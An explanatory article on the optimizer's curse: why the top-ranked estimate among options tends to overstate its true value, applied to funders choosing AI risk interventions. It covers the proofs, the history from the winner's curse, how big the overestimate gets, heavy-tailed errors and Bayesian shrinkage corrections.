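# The optimizer's curse in choosing among AI risk interventions

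## What is the optimizer's curse?

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that arises when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even when the individual estimates don't tend to run high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it can be substantial.

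People who work on AI risk face choices of this kind. AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, for example because their developers lose control of them. A funder can choose among many interventions, such as a research programme, a law or a campaign. Suppose the funder estimates how far each one would reduce the probability of catastrophe per million dollars, and funds the one with the highest estimate. If that estimate is 0.005 percentage points per million dollars, the funder should expect the actual reduction to be smaller.

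### True values, estimates and errors

The expected value of an intervention is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an analyst might estimate that a $5 million campaign for a new law has a 10% chance of success, and that the law would cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If a failed campaign changes nothing, the expected reduction is 0.01 percentage points, or 0.002 points per million dollars.

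That figure is an estimate. The true value is what a perfect analysis would give. Smith and Winkler describe this as an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power, whereas the actual estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study. If a perfect analysis would put the campaign's chance of success at 4%, its true value is 0.0008 points per million dollars. The estimate error is the estimate minus the true value, here 0.0012. Some decision analysts dislike the word "true", because even a perfect analysis depends on what the decision maker knows, but the usage is standard.

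A true value is still an expected value, so a campaign with a high true value can fail through bad luck. That failure would not show that the estimate was wrong.

An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero, whatever the true value is. If many analysts independently made unbiased estimates of the same campaign's value, some estimates would be too high and others too low. Their average would be close to the true value, though any single estimate could still be badly off.

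A funder's prior is the probability they give to each possible true value before seeing the estimate. Their posterior is the probability they give to each value after taking the estimate into account. Both are probability distributions.

For instance, suppose that 900 out of 1,000 proposals achieve nothing, the other 100 each achieve two units of risk reduction, and estimates are exactly right half of the time, two units too high a quarter of the time and two units too low a quarter of the time. These estimates are unbiased, but 225 of the useless proposals will get an estimate of two, compared with only 50 of the useful ones. A funder who knows all this and sees an estimate of two should conclude that the proposal has about an 18% chance of being useful (50 out of 275). So estimates can be unbiased for every true value and still be far too high, on average, among the proposals that score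 well.

### An example with three worthless options

Smith and Winkler illustrate the curse with three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates are unbiased, and their errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one, so about two thirds of the errors lie within one unit of zero. The errors are also independent, so knowing the error on one option doesn't help predict the errors on the others.

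The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a funder who picks that option expects, on average, 0.85 units of value and gets none. This average gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value is the expected disappointment. It grows with the number of options and the size of the errors.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the arithmetic behind the figure. The highest of the three estimates is below zero only if all three are. Each has a one in two chance of being below zero, so the chance that all three are is one in eight. The highest estimate is therefore too high seven times out of eight, although each estimate on its own is too high only half of the time.

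The bias comes from the selection, not from the three estimates themselves. If the analyst repeated the exercise many times and sorted the results each time, the lowest estimate would average −0.85, the middle one zero and the highest 0.85. The errors cancel across the whole list, but the funder acts only on the highest estimate and ignores the low ones that would have balanced it.

Smith and Winkler also give a smaller case, in which two options have the same true value and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, and in three of them at least one estimate is too high. The funder picks a high estimate whenever there is one, so the chosen estimate is one unit too high 75% of the time and one unit too low 25%. On average, it is half a unit too high.

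### The proof

The result does not depend on bell curves, on independent errors or on options of equal value. Call the option with the highest estimate the chosen option, and the option with the highest true value the best option. They may or may not be the same. Then, whatever the errors turn out to be:

estimate of chosen − true value of chosen
≥ estimate of chosen − true value of best
≥ estimate of best − true value of best

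The middle line is no larger than the top line because it subtracts the best option's true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's. The bottom line is no larger than the middle line because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one.

Averaged over all the possible errors, the bottom line is zero, because the best option's estimate is unbiased. The average of the top line, which is the expected disappointment, must therefore be zero or more. In other words, the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the true value of the best option, which is at least as high as the true value of the option chosen. The expected disappointment is zero only if the best option always gets the highest estimate or ties for it. That can happen when the errors are too small to change the order of the options, or when they are large but identical for every option, so that all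 the estimates rise and fall together. If two equal options shared the same error, for example, the chosen estimate would be one unit too high half the time and one unit too low the other half, so it would be right on average.

Even when every option's estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is not, because the best option depends only on the true values, while the funder's choice also depends on the errors. An unbiased estimate is one whose errors average to zero for a particular option, such as the campaign. The highest-scoring option is a different intervention under different errors, and mostly one whose error was favourable.

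The funder may still have chosen well. In the example with three worthless options, every choice was equally good, and the only mistake was to expect 0.85. Andrew Gelman (2026) makes the general point in *The optimizer's curse* that an optimizer's decisions need not be bad, but a naive estimate of their outcomes is too optimistic. The choice itself can also be worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Smith and Winkler's remedy for both problems is to combine each estimate with a prior before ranking the options.

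### Origins

The idea first appeared in the oil industry. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, which they said had paid "something less than the local credit union" since 1950. They proposed that the winner of an auction for a tract tends to be a company that overvalued it. A company's estimates could be right on average across all the tracts it bid on and still be too high for the tracts it won. This became known as the winner's curse. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported a more general form of the hypothesis with a formal model.

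The economist Richard Thaler reviewed the field evidence and found it suggestive but mixed (*The Winner's Curse*, 1988). One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 found that companies lost an average of about $192,000 per lease and that 62% of the leases were dry. Another analysis of the same sales used a different discount rate and different oil prices, and concluded that the companies had made profits. But it also found that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

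Other researchers saw that the effect also occurs outside auctions. In 1974 Keith Brown considered a firm that evaluates many investment projects and adopts a few. The adopted projects will tend to earn less than the firm projected, even if its projections were unbiased for the full set. Richard Harrison and James March generalised this in 1984, using the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between a decision's outcome and what the decision maker expected. Thaler illustrates their result with a university department hiring a new colleague. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it hires will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations.

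Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006 and offered a Bayesian correction. A year later, Gelman and two co-authors independently published a version for decision trees, which are plans that contain many later choices. If a planner assumes that each later choice will bring the payoff of whichever branch now looks better, the overestimates add up and the whole plan looks better than it is.

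### How it differs from similar effects

The winner's curse arises in auctions, where many bidders estimate the value of one object and the bidding picks out a high estimate. In the optimizer's curse, one person estimates the value of many options and chooses among them. Because auctions involve a price, Thaler separates winners who pay more than the object is worth from winners who make a profit, but a smaller one than expected. A funder has no rivals to outbid, so the only part that applies is getting less value than expected. A bidder can allow for the curse by bidding less, but a funder has to adjust the estimate.

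Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. It works in both directions and requires no choice. For example, the students with the worst marks on one exam tend to do better on the next. The optimizer's curse is about how the estimate for a selected option compares with its true value, rather than with a second measurement. A funder may see both effects at once. If an analyst re-estimates the top-ranked intervention with independent errors, the new estimate will usually be lower.

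Ordinary optimism inflates estimates across the whole list of options, including those nobody funds, but the optimizer's curse can arise even when the estimates are accurate on average. Someone who sees only the funded projects cannot easily tell the two apart. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that even rational people will look overoptimistic if they disagree about which actions are likely to work and each picks the one that seems most likely to succeed. They more often pick actions whose chances they have overestimated than actions whose chances they have underestimated.

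Because of selection, the estimates that people act on can be too high even when a group's estimates are too low on average. In an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, which Thaler describes, business students bid in 48 auctions for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. This was an auction and not a ranking by one person, but the same lesson about selection applies. If the estimates are optimistic to begin with, the optimizer's curse adds to that error.

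### Why AI risk is exposed to it

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) was an early application of the idea to AI risk. Muehlhauser imagined that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, receives a complex analysis in which an intervention against AI risk has astronomical expected value, and feels sceptical. Muehlhauser argued that some scepticism is justified, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave.

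Choosing among AI risk interventions meets all the conditions for the curse. There are many possible interventions, each with many variants. Estimates of their value are rough because they multiply guesses about how likely a catastrophe is, whether a project will succeed, and how much its success would matter. An error in any of these guesses carries through to the result.

Funders of AI risk work can learn much less from outcomes than oil companies can. An oil company drills and finds out whether the tract is dry, and after a few hundred leases it can compare its estimates with its returns. A funder of AI risk work may never be able to make that comparison. If an intervention lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, the most likely outcome is no catastrophe, with or without the intervention. It would take thousands of comparable worlds to tell the two probabilities apart from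 outcomes alone. The funder can find some errors by observing intermediate results, such as whether a law passed or a research method worked, but these results don't show how much the law or the method reduced the risk, which is often the roughest part of the estimate.

Feedback doesn't guarantee learning either. Thaler describes an experiment in which 69 business students played a related bidding game 20 times and saw their results after each round. Every positive bid lost money on average, but only five students learned to bid a dollar or less.

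## How large is the overestimate likely to be?

A funder learns so little from outcomes that it has to work out the size of the overestimate from the factors it depends on, which are how many options the funder considered, how much the options' true values differ, how large the errors are likely to be, and whether the options share the same errors.

### The number of options

If all the options have the same true value and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected disappointment is the standard deviation of the errors times a factor that depends only on the number of options.

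| Options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler calculated the values for up to ten options. For 100 options, the value follows from a table in Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). The gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 5.015 standard deviations, so the highest draw averages half that, or about 2.51 standard deviations, above the mean. For other lists of up to 100 million options, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give a simple formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. With n options, the highest draw averages about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean.

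Suppose that every intervention on a list truly lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points per million dollars, and that the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.001. With three interventions, the highest estimate averages 0.00285. With 30, it averages 0.00404, about twice the true value. An analyst could remove the overestimate in the 30-intervention case by subtracting 2.04 standard deviations from every estimate, but this is a much larger correction than ordinary caution would make, and each individual estimate would then be too low about 98% of the time.

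The expected overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. Going from ten options to 100 adds about one standard deviation of the estimation error, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.7. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln n) standard deviations for n options, which holds even if the errors are not independent. For a funder with ten options, doubling the size of the errors would increase the expected overestimate as much as expanding the list to nearly 600 options. So the overestimate usually depends more on the accuracy of the estimates than on the number of options.

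The list of options includes ones the funder dismissed without writing anything down. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst argued that someone who compares how promising several causes feel is also making uncertain estimates and choosing the highest, though the analyst allowed that looking at an option from several angles may reduce the problem. The blogger titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) argues that replacing a calculation with a gut feeling makes the curse worse, because it adds another way for the ranking to go wrong.

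How much the dismissed options add to the overestimate depends on how far the later estimates share the errors of the first impressions. Suppose a funder skims 100 equally good proposals, keeps the three that look best and then estimates those three carefully. If the careful estimates repeat the first impressions, errors included, the funder has in effect chosen the best of 100, and the expected disappointment is 2.51 standard deviations. If they rest on fresh evidence with independent errors, the skimming adds nothing to the expected disappointment, which is then 0.85 standard deviations. Most real shortlists probably fall in between.

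### Differences in true value

The overestimate is largest when the options have equal true values. When one option is much better than the rest, it gets the highest estimate almost regardless of its error. The funder then chooses it whether its error is favourable or unfavourable, so the errors nearly average out.

Smith and Winkler measured this effect with three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The figures in their 2006 paper were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation, so they published new ones in 2007 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The old figures still appear elsewhere, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes. In the table below, the separation is the gap between one option's true value and the next. The separation and the disappointment are both in standard deviations of the error.

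| Separation | Disappointment printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The corrected disappointment is about two and a half times the printed figure at a separation of one, and about four times the printed figure at a separation of two. The curse fades as options become easier to tell apart, but much more slowly than the original paper implied.

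In a simulation by titotal, a charity evaluator ranked 30 interventions by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true values followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, an overestimate of around 25%.

A formula gives nearly the same answer. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σₜ and σₑ, then

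expected disappointment = M × σₑ² / √(σₑ² + σₜ²)

where M is the multiple from the first table. The square root is the standard deviation of the estimates, so M times the square root is how far the top estimate stands above the average. On average, error accounts for a fraction σₑ² / (σₑ² + σₜ²) of that lead. With titotal's numbers, the expected disappointment is 46 lives.

If the errors are four times as large, with a standard deviation of 200 lives, the top estimate averages about 457 lives, while the true value of the chosen intervention averages about 91. The expected disappointment rises eightfold, to about 365 lives. Larger errors inflate the winning estimate and also make the choice of intervention depend more on luck.

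### Estimates that multiply several guesses

In work on AI risk, the errors can easily be larger than the true differences. An estimate might be the product of five guesses:

- the probability of a catastrophe
- the share of that probability that comes from the problem the intervention addresses
- the chance that the project succeeds
- the fraction of the problem that success would remove
- the share of the project that an extra million dollars pays for

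Suppose each guess is typically too high or too low by a factor of about three. The error then has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten.

Multiplying the guesses adds their logarithms. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add, so the total has a standard deviation of √5 × 0.5 = 1.12, which is a factor of about 13. Now suppose a funder estimates ten equally good interventions this way and picks the highest. On the logarithmic scale, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 1.54 × 1.12 = 1.72, which is a factor of about 50. If each intervention truly lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.0001 percentage points per million dollars, the winning estimate would typically be about 0.005 percentage points.

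In a simple model, the analyst at Coverage Critic also found that the overstatement "grows wildly" as the factors become more uncertain.

The factor of 50 holds if all ten interventions are equally good. If their true values vary as widely as the errors do, the typical overstatement falls to a factor of about 16. The model also works better for small quantities than for large ones. For example, a funder's estimate that a project has a 60% chance of success cannot be three times too low, because the true chance would then exceed 100%.

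Errors of this kind also bias estimates even without selection. A guess that is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low averages about five times the true value, since (10 + 0.1) / 2 = 5.05, even though its errors average zero on a logarithmic scale. In the example with five guesses, each guess averages 1.94 times the right figure, so their product averages about 27 times the true value before anyone chooses an intervention.

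These estimates are therefore not unbiased in the sense Smith and Winkler's proof requires. If the analyst divided every estimate by 27 to remove the first bias, the highest of the ten would still average about eight times its true value. A few enormous overestimates would account for much of that average.

### Errors that the options share

A mistake that every estimate shares doesn't change the ranking. For example, if they all use a total probability of AI catastrophe that is three times too high, each estimate will be three times too high.

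In the example with five guesses, if the ten interventions share one guess, only the other four can affect their ranking. The errors in those four have a combined standard deviation of 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, and selection inflates the winner's estimate by a factor of about 35 instead of 50. If the interventions share four of the five guesses, the factor falls to about six.

Smith and Winkler expected shared errors to be common in practice. In the pages that Ben-Haim reproduces, their example is several strategies for one research project that all depend on the same probability of technical success. Several plans for developing an oil field might likewise rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds.

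Errors have to be strongly correlated before the curse becomes small. If the errors are normal and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the expected disappointment among equally good options is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it by only 29%, and a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

Errors can also go in opposite directions, which makes the curse worse. Suppose two research programmes rest on rival theories of how advanced AI systems will fail. A funder who gives too much credence to one theory will overestimate one programme and underestimate the other. If the programmes are equally good and each estimate is off by one unit, the funder will always pick the overestimated programme and be disappointed by a full unit. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, the expected disappointment would be half a unit.

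Whether an error is shared also depends on what the funder is comparing. A mistake about the total level of AI risk is common to the estimates for two AI safety projects, but if a funder compares an AI safety project with a vaccine programme, the mistake is in only the AI safety estimate and has its full effect on the ranking.

### Funding whatever clears a bar

Many funders support every proposal whose estimate is high enough, rather than picking a single winner. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, pointed out that satisficing, or accepting any option that is good enough, also leads to systematic overvaluation. Marks considers this curse more general than either the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It requires no rival bidders and no ranking, so it can affect a funder who looks at one proposal on its own.

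The cause is again selection. A proposal near the bar gets funded if its error is favourable and rejected if it isn't, so the funded estimates contain too many favourable errors. With normal errors, the effect depends on how far the true value is from the bar:

- If the true value is one standard deviation below the bar, the proposal has a 16% chance of clearing it. When it does, its estimate is too high by an average of 1.5 standard deviations.
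- If the true value is exactly at the bar, the proposal clears it half of the time, with an average overestimate of 0.8.
- If the true value is two standard deviations above the bar, the proposal clears it 98% of the time, with an average overestimate of only 0.06.

The curse's overall effect depends on the quality of the proposals. A funder who receives mostly excellent proposals will be little affected, but one who receives hundreds of weak proposals and a few good ones may fund many whose estimates were high only by chance. A higher bar rejects more of the weak proposals, but those that still pass needed larger errors to do so. If every proposal is worthless, those that clear a bar of one standard deviation have estimates that average 1.5 standard deviations, and those that clear a bar of two average 2.4.

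Dividing the money among several leading options helps only a little, because the second and third highest estimates are usually too high as well. If a funder splits a grant equally among the top three of ten equal options, the expected disappointment is about 1.07 standard deviations, down from 1.54 for the top option alone.

### Heavy-tailed errors

So far the errors have mostly followed a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. The number of options matters much more if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly as its size increases. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x². The largest error on a list then grows roughly with the square root of the number of options, so going from ten options to 1,000 makes it about ten times as large, compared with about twice as large for normal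 errors.

Heavy-tailed errors can also make a high estimate useless for identifying good interventions. Suppose that all interventions have true values between zero and two, and that one estimate in 100 contains a mistake, such as a wrong unit, that adds 100. If the other errors are small, every estimate above 50 contains such a mistake. If the mistake is equally likely for good and bad interventions, those with estimates above 50 are on average no better than the rest.

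Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind. They were writing about the training of AI systems, where the estimate is the reward that a learned model gives to a system's behaviour. Call the true value V and the error X, so that the estimate is X + V. The theorem has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, the chance that their sum exceeds x must approach twice the chance that a single error does, as x grows. In other words, when the sum is huge, one of the two errors is usually responsible for nearly all of it.
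- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X. For some number p greater than one, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must approach zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, as the threshold t increases, the expected true value of options whose estimates are at least t approaches the average true value of all options. A funder who sets an extremely high bar does no better, on average, than one who picks at random. An option could clear the bar because its true value is huge or because the error in its estimate is huge, but huge errors are so much more common that they account for almost every case.

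Normally distributed errors lead to the opposite result. Kwa and colleagues also proved that the expected true value of the options above the bar rises without limit as the bar rises, provided that the errors have a sufficiently light tail and are independent of the true values, and that the true values have a finite mean but no upper limit. The estimates are still too high, but a higher estimate is still a reason to expect a higher true value.

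Whether errors are independent of true values matters even if the estimates are unbiased. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Estimates are exact for options whose true value is above 1 or below −1, and have large normal errors for the rest. As the selection threshold rises, nearly all of the options above it come from the middle group, so even an option with an enormous estimate probably has a true value of no more than 1.

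A long tail in the errors should strengthen the curse, titotal notes, whereas a long tail in the true values should weaken it. If a few interventions really are thousands of times better than the rest, as some people believe, an extreme estimate is more likely to belong to one of them.

It is hard to say how closely estimates of AI risk interventions fit the theorem. The theorem describes what happens as the bar rises without limit, but doesn't specify how high the bar has to be before selection stops working. No intervention can lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 100 percentage points, so a sensible estimate of the reduction is also bounded, and its errors cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it can take large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

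Multiplying guesses produces errors that have a heavy tail on the ordinary scale but are not independent of the true values, as the condition requires, because a tenfold overestimate of a large benefit is a bigger error than a tenfold overestimate of a small one. In the earlier example, the errors are normal and independent of the true values on the logarithmic scale, so a higher estimate is still a sign of a better intervention, even if the estimate is 50 times too high.

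## How does Bayesian shrinkage correct an estimate?

Shrinkage combines an estimate with a prior, which removes the expected overestimate while keeping the information in a high estimate. In the earlier example with 1,000 proposals, a proposal with an estimate of two had an 18% chance of being useful, so its posterior mean, the average true value given the estimate, was only 0.36. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, the same calculation reduces to a short formula.

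### The normal model

Suppose that a funder's prior for an intervention's true value x is a normal distribution with mean m and variance T. The estimate V equals x plus a normal error with mean zero and variance S. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each x is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting the estimate V if x is the true value:

posterior of x ∝ exp(−(x − m)² / 2T) × exp(−(V − x)² / 2S)

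Expanding the squares and collecting the terms that contain x gives the exponent

−½ [x² (1/T + 1/S) − 2x (m/T + V/S)]

This is the exponent of another normal distribution, with variance 1 / (1/T + 1/S) and mean

(m/T + V/S) / (1/T + 1/S)

Multiplying the top and bottom by TS gives the shrinkage formula:

posterior mean = wV + (1 − w)m, where w = T / (T + S)

If the estimate is exact, S is zero and w is one, so the funder can use the estimate without adjusting it. As the errors grow, w falls toward zero and the posterior mean approaches the prior mean.

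Suppose a funder believes that interventions of a certain kind lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points per million dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001. An analyst estimates 0.005 for one of them, with a standard error of 0.002. In thousandths of a percentage point, m = 1, T = 1, S = 4 and V = 5. The weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the posterior mean is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, or 0.0018 percentage points. The posterior variance is 0.8, so the posterior standard deviation is about 0.0009 percentage points. If better research halved the standard error and the estimate stayed at 0.005, the weight would rise to 0.5 and the posterior mean to 0.003.

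A derivation published by GiveWell includes a more extreme case. Men's heights average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and a measuring method has errors with a standard deviation of 30. If the method gives 100 inches for Allan and 20 inches for Bob, their posterior means are 69.3 and 68.5 inches, an expected difference of less than one inch.

### Why the expected disappointment disappears

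If the prior and the error model are right, a funder who chooses the intervention with the highest posterior mean has an expected disappointment of zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let Pᵢ be the average true value of intervention i given all the estimates, and let c be the intervention with the highest Pᵢ.

1. The choice of c depends only on the estimates, so anyone who knows the estimates also knows c.
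2. Given those estimates, the true value of c averages P꜀, because that is how P is defined. The average of P꜀ minus the true value is therefore zero.
3. Step 2 holds for every possible set of estimates, so the average over all of them is also zero.

The proof doesn't require normal distributions, independent errors or equally reliable estimates. But if the errors are correlated, the estimate for one option carries information about the others, so each P has to be based on all the estimates.

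The same reasoning shows that, whatever the estimates are, the funder does at least as well on average by choosing the option with the highest posterior mean as by choosing the one with the highest raw estimate. Shrinkage improves the choice when it changes which option ranks first, which can happen if some estimates are rougher than others.

The proof does not depend on the number of options, so the funder should not subtract a further penalty for having compared many of them. In titotal's simulation of 30 interventions, w is 10,000/(10,000 + 2,500) = 0.8, so shrinkage takes 20% off each estimate. The highest estimate averages about 228 lives, and 20% of that is the expected disappointment of 46 lives. With 1,000 interventions, the highest estimate would average about 362 lives and be about 72 too high, which is again 20%. A longer list produces a higher top estimate on average, and the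 formula takes more lives off a higher estimate.

Picking the option with the highest posterior mean introduces no new bias, provided that the prior is right. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates, which might suffer from the same problem. Smith and Winkler's answer, which another commenter quoted, is that the posterior means are unbiased given the estimates, which the funder knows when choosing, whereas the original estimates are unbiased given the true values, which the funder doesn't know.

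### When selection still needs a correction

Statisticians have disagreed about how general this result is. A. P. Dawid argued in 1994 that a posterior needs no adjustment for selection because it already takes the observed data into account. Later work showed that whether it needs adjustment depends on how the selection happened. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with two examples from online experiments.

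In one example, a company tests many product changes and launches those whose estimated effects exceed a threshold. The company needs no correction beyond shrinkage, because whether a change exceeds the threshold depends only on its estimate. Someone who already knows the estimate learns nothing more from the fact that it exceeded the threshold. The probability of exceeding the threshold appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, so it cancels.

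In the other example, the company tests a single change many times and estimates its effect using only the tests that cleared the bar. Here the company does need a correction, because the discarded tests were also evidence about that change.

A funder could face the same problem if an advocate commissions five independent estimates of one intervention and shows the funder only the highest. The error in that estimate averages 1.16 standard deviations rather than zero, so a funder who applies the ordinary formula will still expect too much. The funder needs to see the other four estimates, or at least know that they exist. This problem does not arise when the funder compares five interventions with one estimate each.

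### When the prior is wrong

The proof assumes that the funder's prior matches the distribution the true values come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows why this matters with a puzzle. If the prior is extremely wide, w is close to one and the posterior means are almost the same as the raw estimates. Choosing the highest raw estimate leads to disappointment, so how can choosing the highest posterior mean avoid it?

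A wide prior is right only if the true values differ enormously. In that case, errors would rarely change the order of the options, and there would be little disappointment to remove. If the true values are close together, a wide prior leaves most of the curse uncorrected. According to the post, this is probably the usual situation, because people who know little tend to choose priors that are too wide. *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates* reports that Karnofsky also opposed using a weak prior as a reason to take rough estimates literally.

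It is possible to calculate how much disappointment remains. Suppose that the funder has the right prior mean but uses a weight w′ instead of the correct w, and that all the estimates are equally reliable. Then

remaining disappointment = (w′ − w) × M × √(T + S)

where M is the multiple for the number of options, such as 2.04 for 30 options. Take the version of titotal's example in which the errors have a standard deviation of 200 lives. The highest of 30 estimates averages 457, and the correct weight is 0.2. A funder who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 200 lives instead of 100 will use a weight of 0.5. They will expect about 228 lives and get 91. The disappointment of 137 lives is still much better than the 365 they would face without any shrinkage.

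Only the ratio of S to T affects the weight, so a funder who knows the spread of the true values but thinks the errors are half as large as they are will make exactly the same mistake. The opposite mistake leads the funder to expect too little. If they believed that the true values had a standard deviation of 50 lives, they would expect about 27 lives and still get 91.

A fraction 1 − w of any error in the prior mean carries through to every option's posterior mean. With a weight of 0.2 on the estimate, a prior mean that is ten units too high makes the posterior mean eight units too high. The rougher the estimates are, the more the result depends on the prior.

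### The log-normal version

When an estimate is the product of several guesses, the normal model works better on a logarithmic scale. This treats the quantity as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The analyst takes the logarithms of the estimate and the prior median, applies the shrinkage formula, and converts the result back to the ordinary scale.

Exponentiating the posterior mean of the logarithm gives the posterior median, which is lower than the mean because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail. To get the mean, the analyst adds half the posterior variance of the logarithm before exponentiating. *Bayesian Dragons* uses the same formula for insurance losses, where a loss whose logarithm has mean µ and variance ϖ has an expected value of exp(µ + ϖ/2).

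Suppose the prior median is 0.0001 percentage points per million dollars, and the prior's standard deviation is 0.5 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about three. An analyst multiplies five guesses, as in the earlier example, and gets 0.01. The error in this estimate has a standard deviation of 1.12 on the same scale, a factor of about 13. The estimate therefore gets a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 1.25), or one sixth. The estimate is 100 times the prior median, and 100 to the power of one sixth is 2.15, so the posterior median is about 0.00022.

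The posterior variance is 0.208 on the base-10 log scale, or 1.10 in natural logarithms. Adding half of the natural-log variance to the log mean multiplies the median by exp(0.55) = 1.74, which gives a posterior mean of about 0.00037. The raw estimate was 27 times as large. An analyst who reported the median instead of the mean would understate the expected value by 42%.

A simpler formula gives the same answer:

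posterior mean = (estimate)ʷ × (prior mean)¹⁻ʷ

The posterior variance of the logarithm is 1 − w times the prior variance, where w is the weight given to the estimate. So as an estimate gets rougher, its posterior mean moves toward the prior mean, not the prior median. If the estimate were worthless, a funder would be left with the prior mean, which in this example is 0.00019, almost twice the median. Shrinkage therefore raises a rough estimate that is below the prior mean and lowers one that is above it.

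The width of the prior matters more here than in the normal model, because it affects both the weight and the prior mean. If one standard deviation of the prior were a factor of ten instead of three, the prior mean would be 14 times the median. The same estimate of 0.01 would then have a posterior mean of about 0.0034, nine times the previous value. Two funders who agree about the typical intervention and the estimate could therefore reach very different answers if they disagree about how rare excellent interventions are. If an analyst also estimates the variance of the logarithm from the data, using standard vague priors, the posterior mean can be infinite.

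The analyst also needs to know whether the errors average out on the ordinary scale or the logarithmic one. GiveWell's derivation describes the error as a multiplier with a mean of one, but assumes its logarithm averages zero. This gives the multiplier a median of one and a higher mean, about 27 in the example with five guesses. If the estimates were right on average on the ordinary scale, the analyst would have to multiply them by about 27 before applying the formula.

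### Learning the prior from the options

A funder who doesn't know the prior may be able to learn it from the estimates, an approach called empirical Bayes. The average of the estimates serves as the prior mean. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is T + S, so subtracting the error variance S from the observed variance gives an estimate of T.

Suppose ten estimates have an average of 2 and a variance of 5, and the error variance is known to be 4. Then T is about 1 and the weight is 0.2. An intervention with an estimate of 6 gets a posterior mean of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8.

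Ten options are too few to estimate the weight reliably. The variance of ten normal estimates has a standard error of nearly half its size, so the weight could easily fall anywhere between 0 and 0.46. With 1,000 options, the range would be 0.16 to 0.23. The analyst must also know S from some other source, because the spread of the estimates gives only the sum of T and S.

Empirical Bayes is closely related to a result that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. They showed that, for three or more normally distributed estimates of equal accuracy, shrinking all of them toward a fixed point by an amount that depends on the data lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. The guarantee applies only to the total across all the options, so the estimate for a single outstanding option may become less accurate.

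A hierarchical model also puts a prior on m and T. The estimates then shrink toward a weighted average of their own mean and the funder's initial guess at the prior mean. Smith and Winkler recommended this approach. In a 2007 paper on decision trees, Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu compared it in simulations with the parametric bootstrap, in which the analyst simulates new data from a fitted model, repeats the choice many times, and measures the size of the overestimate.

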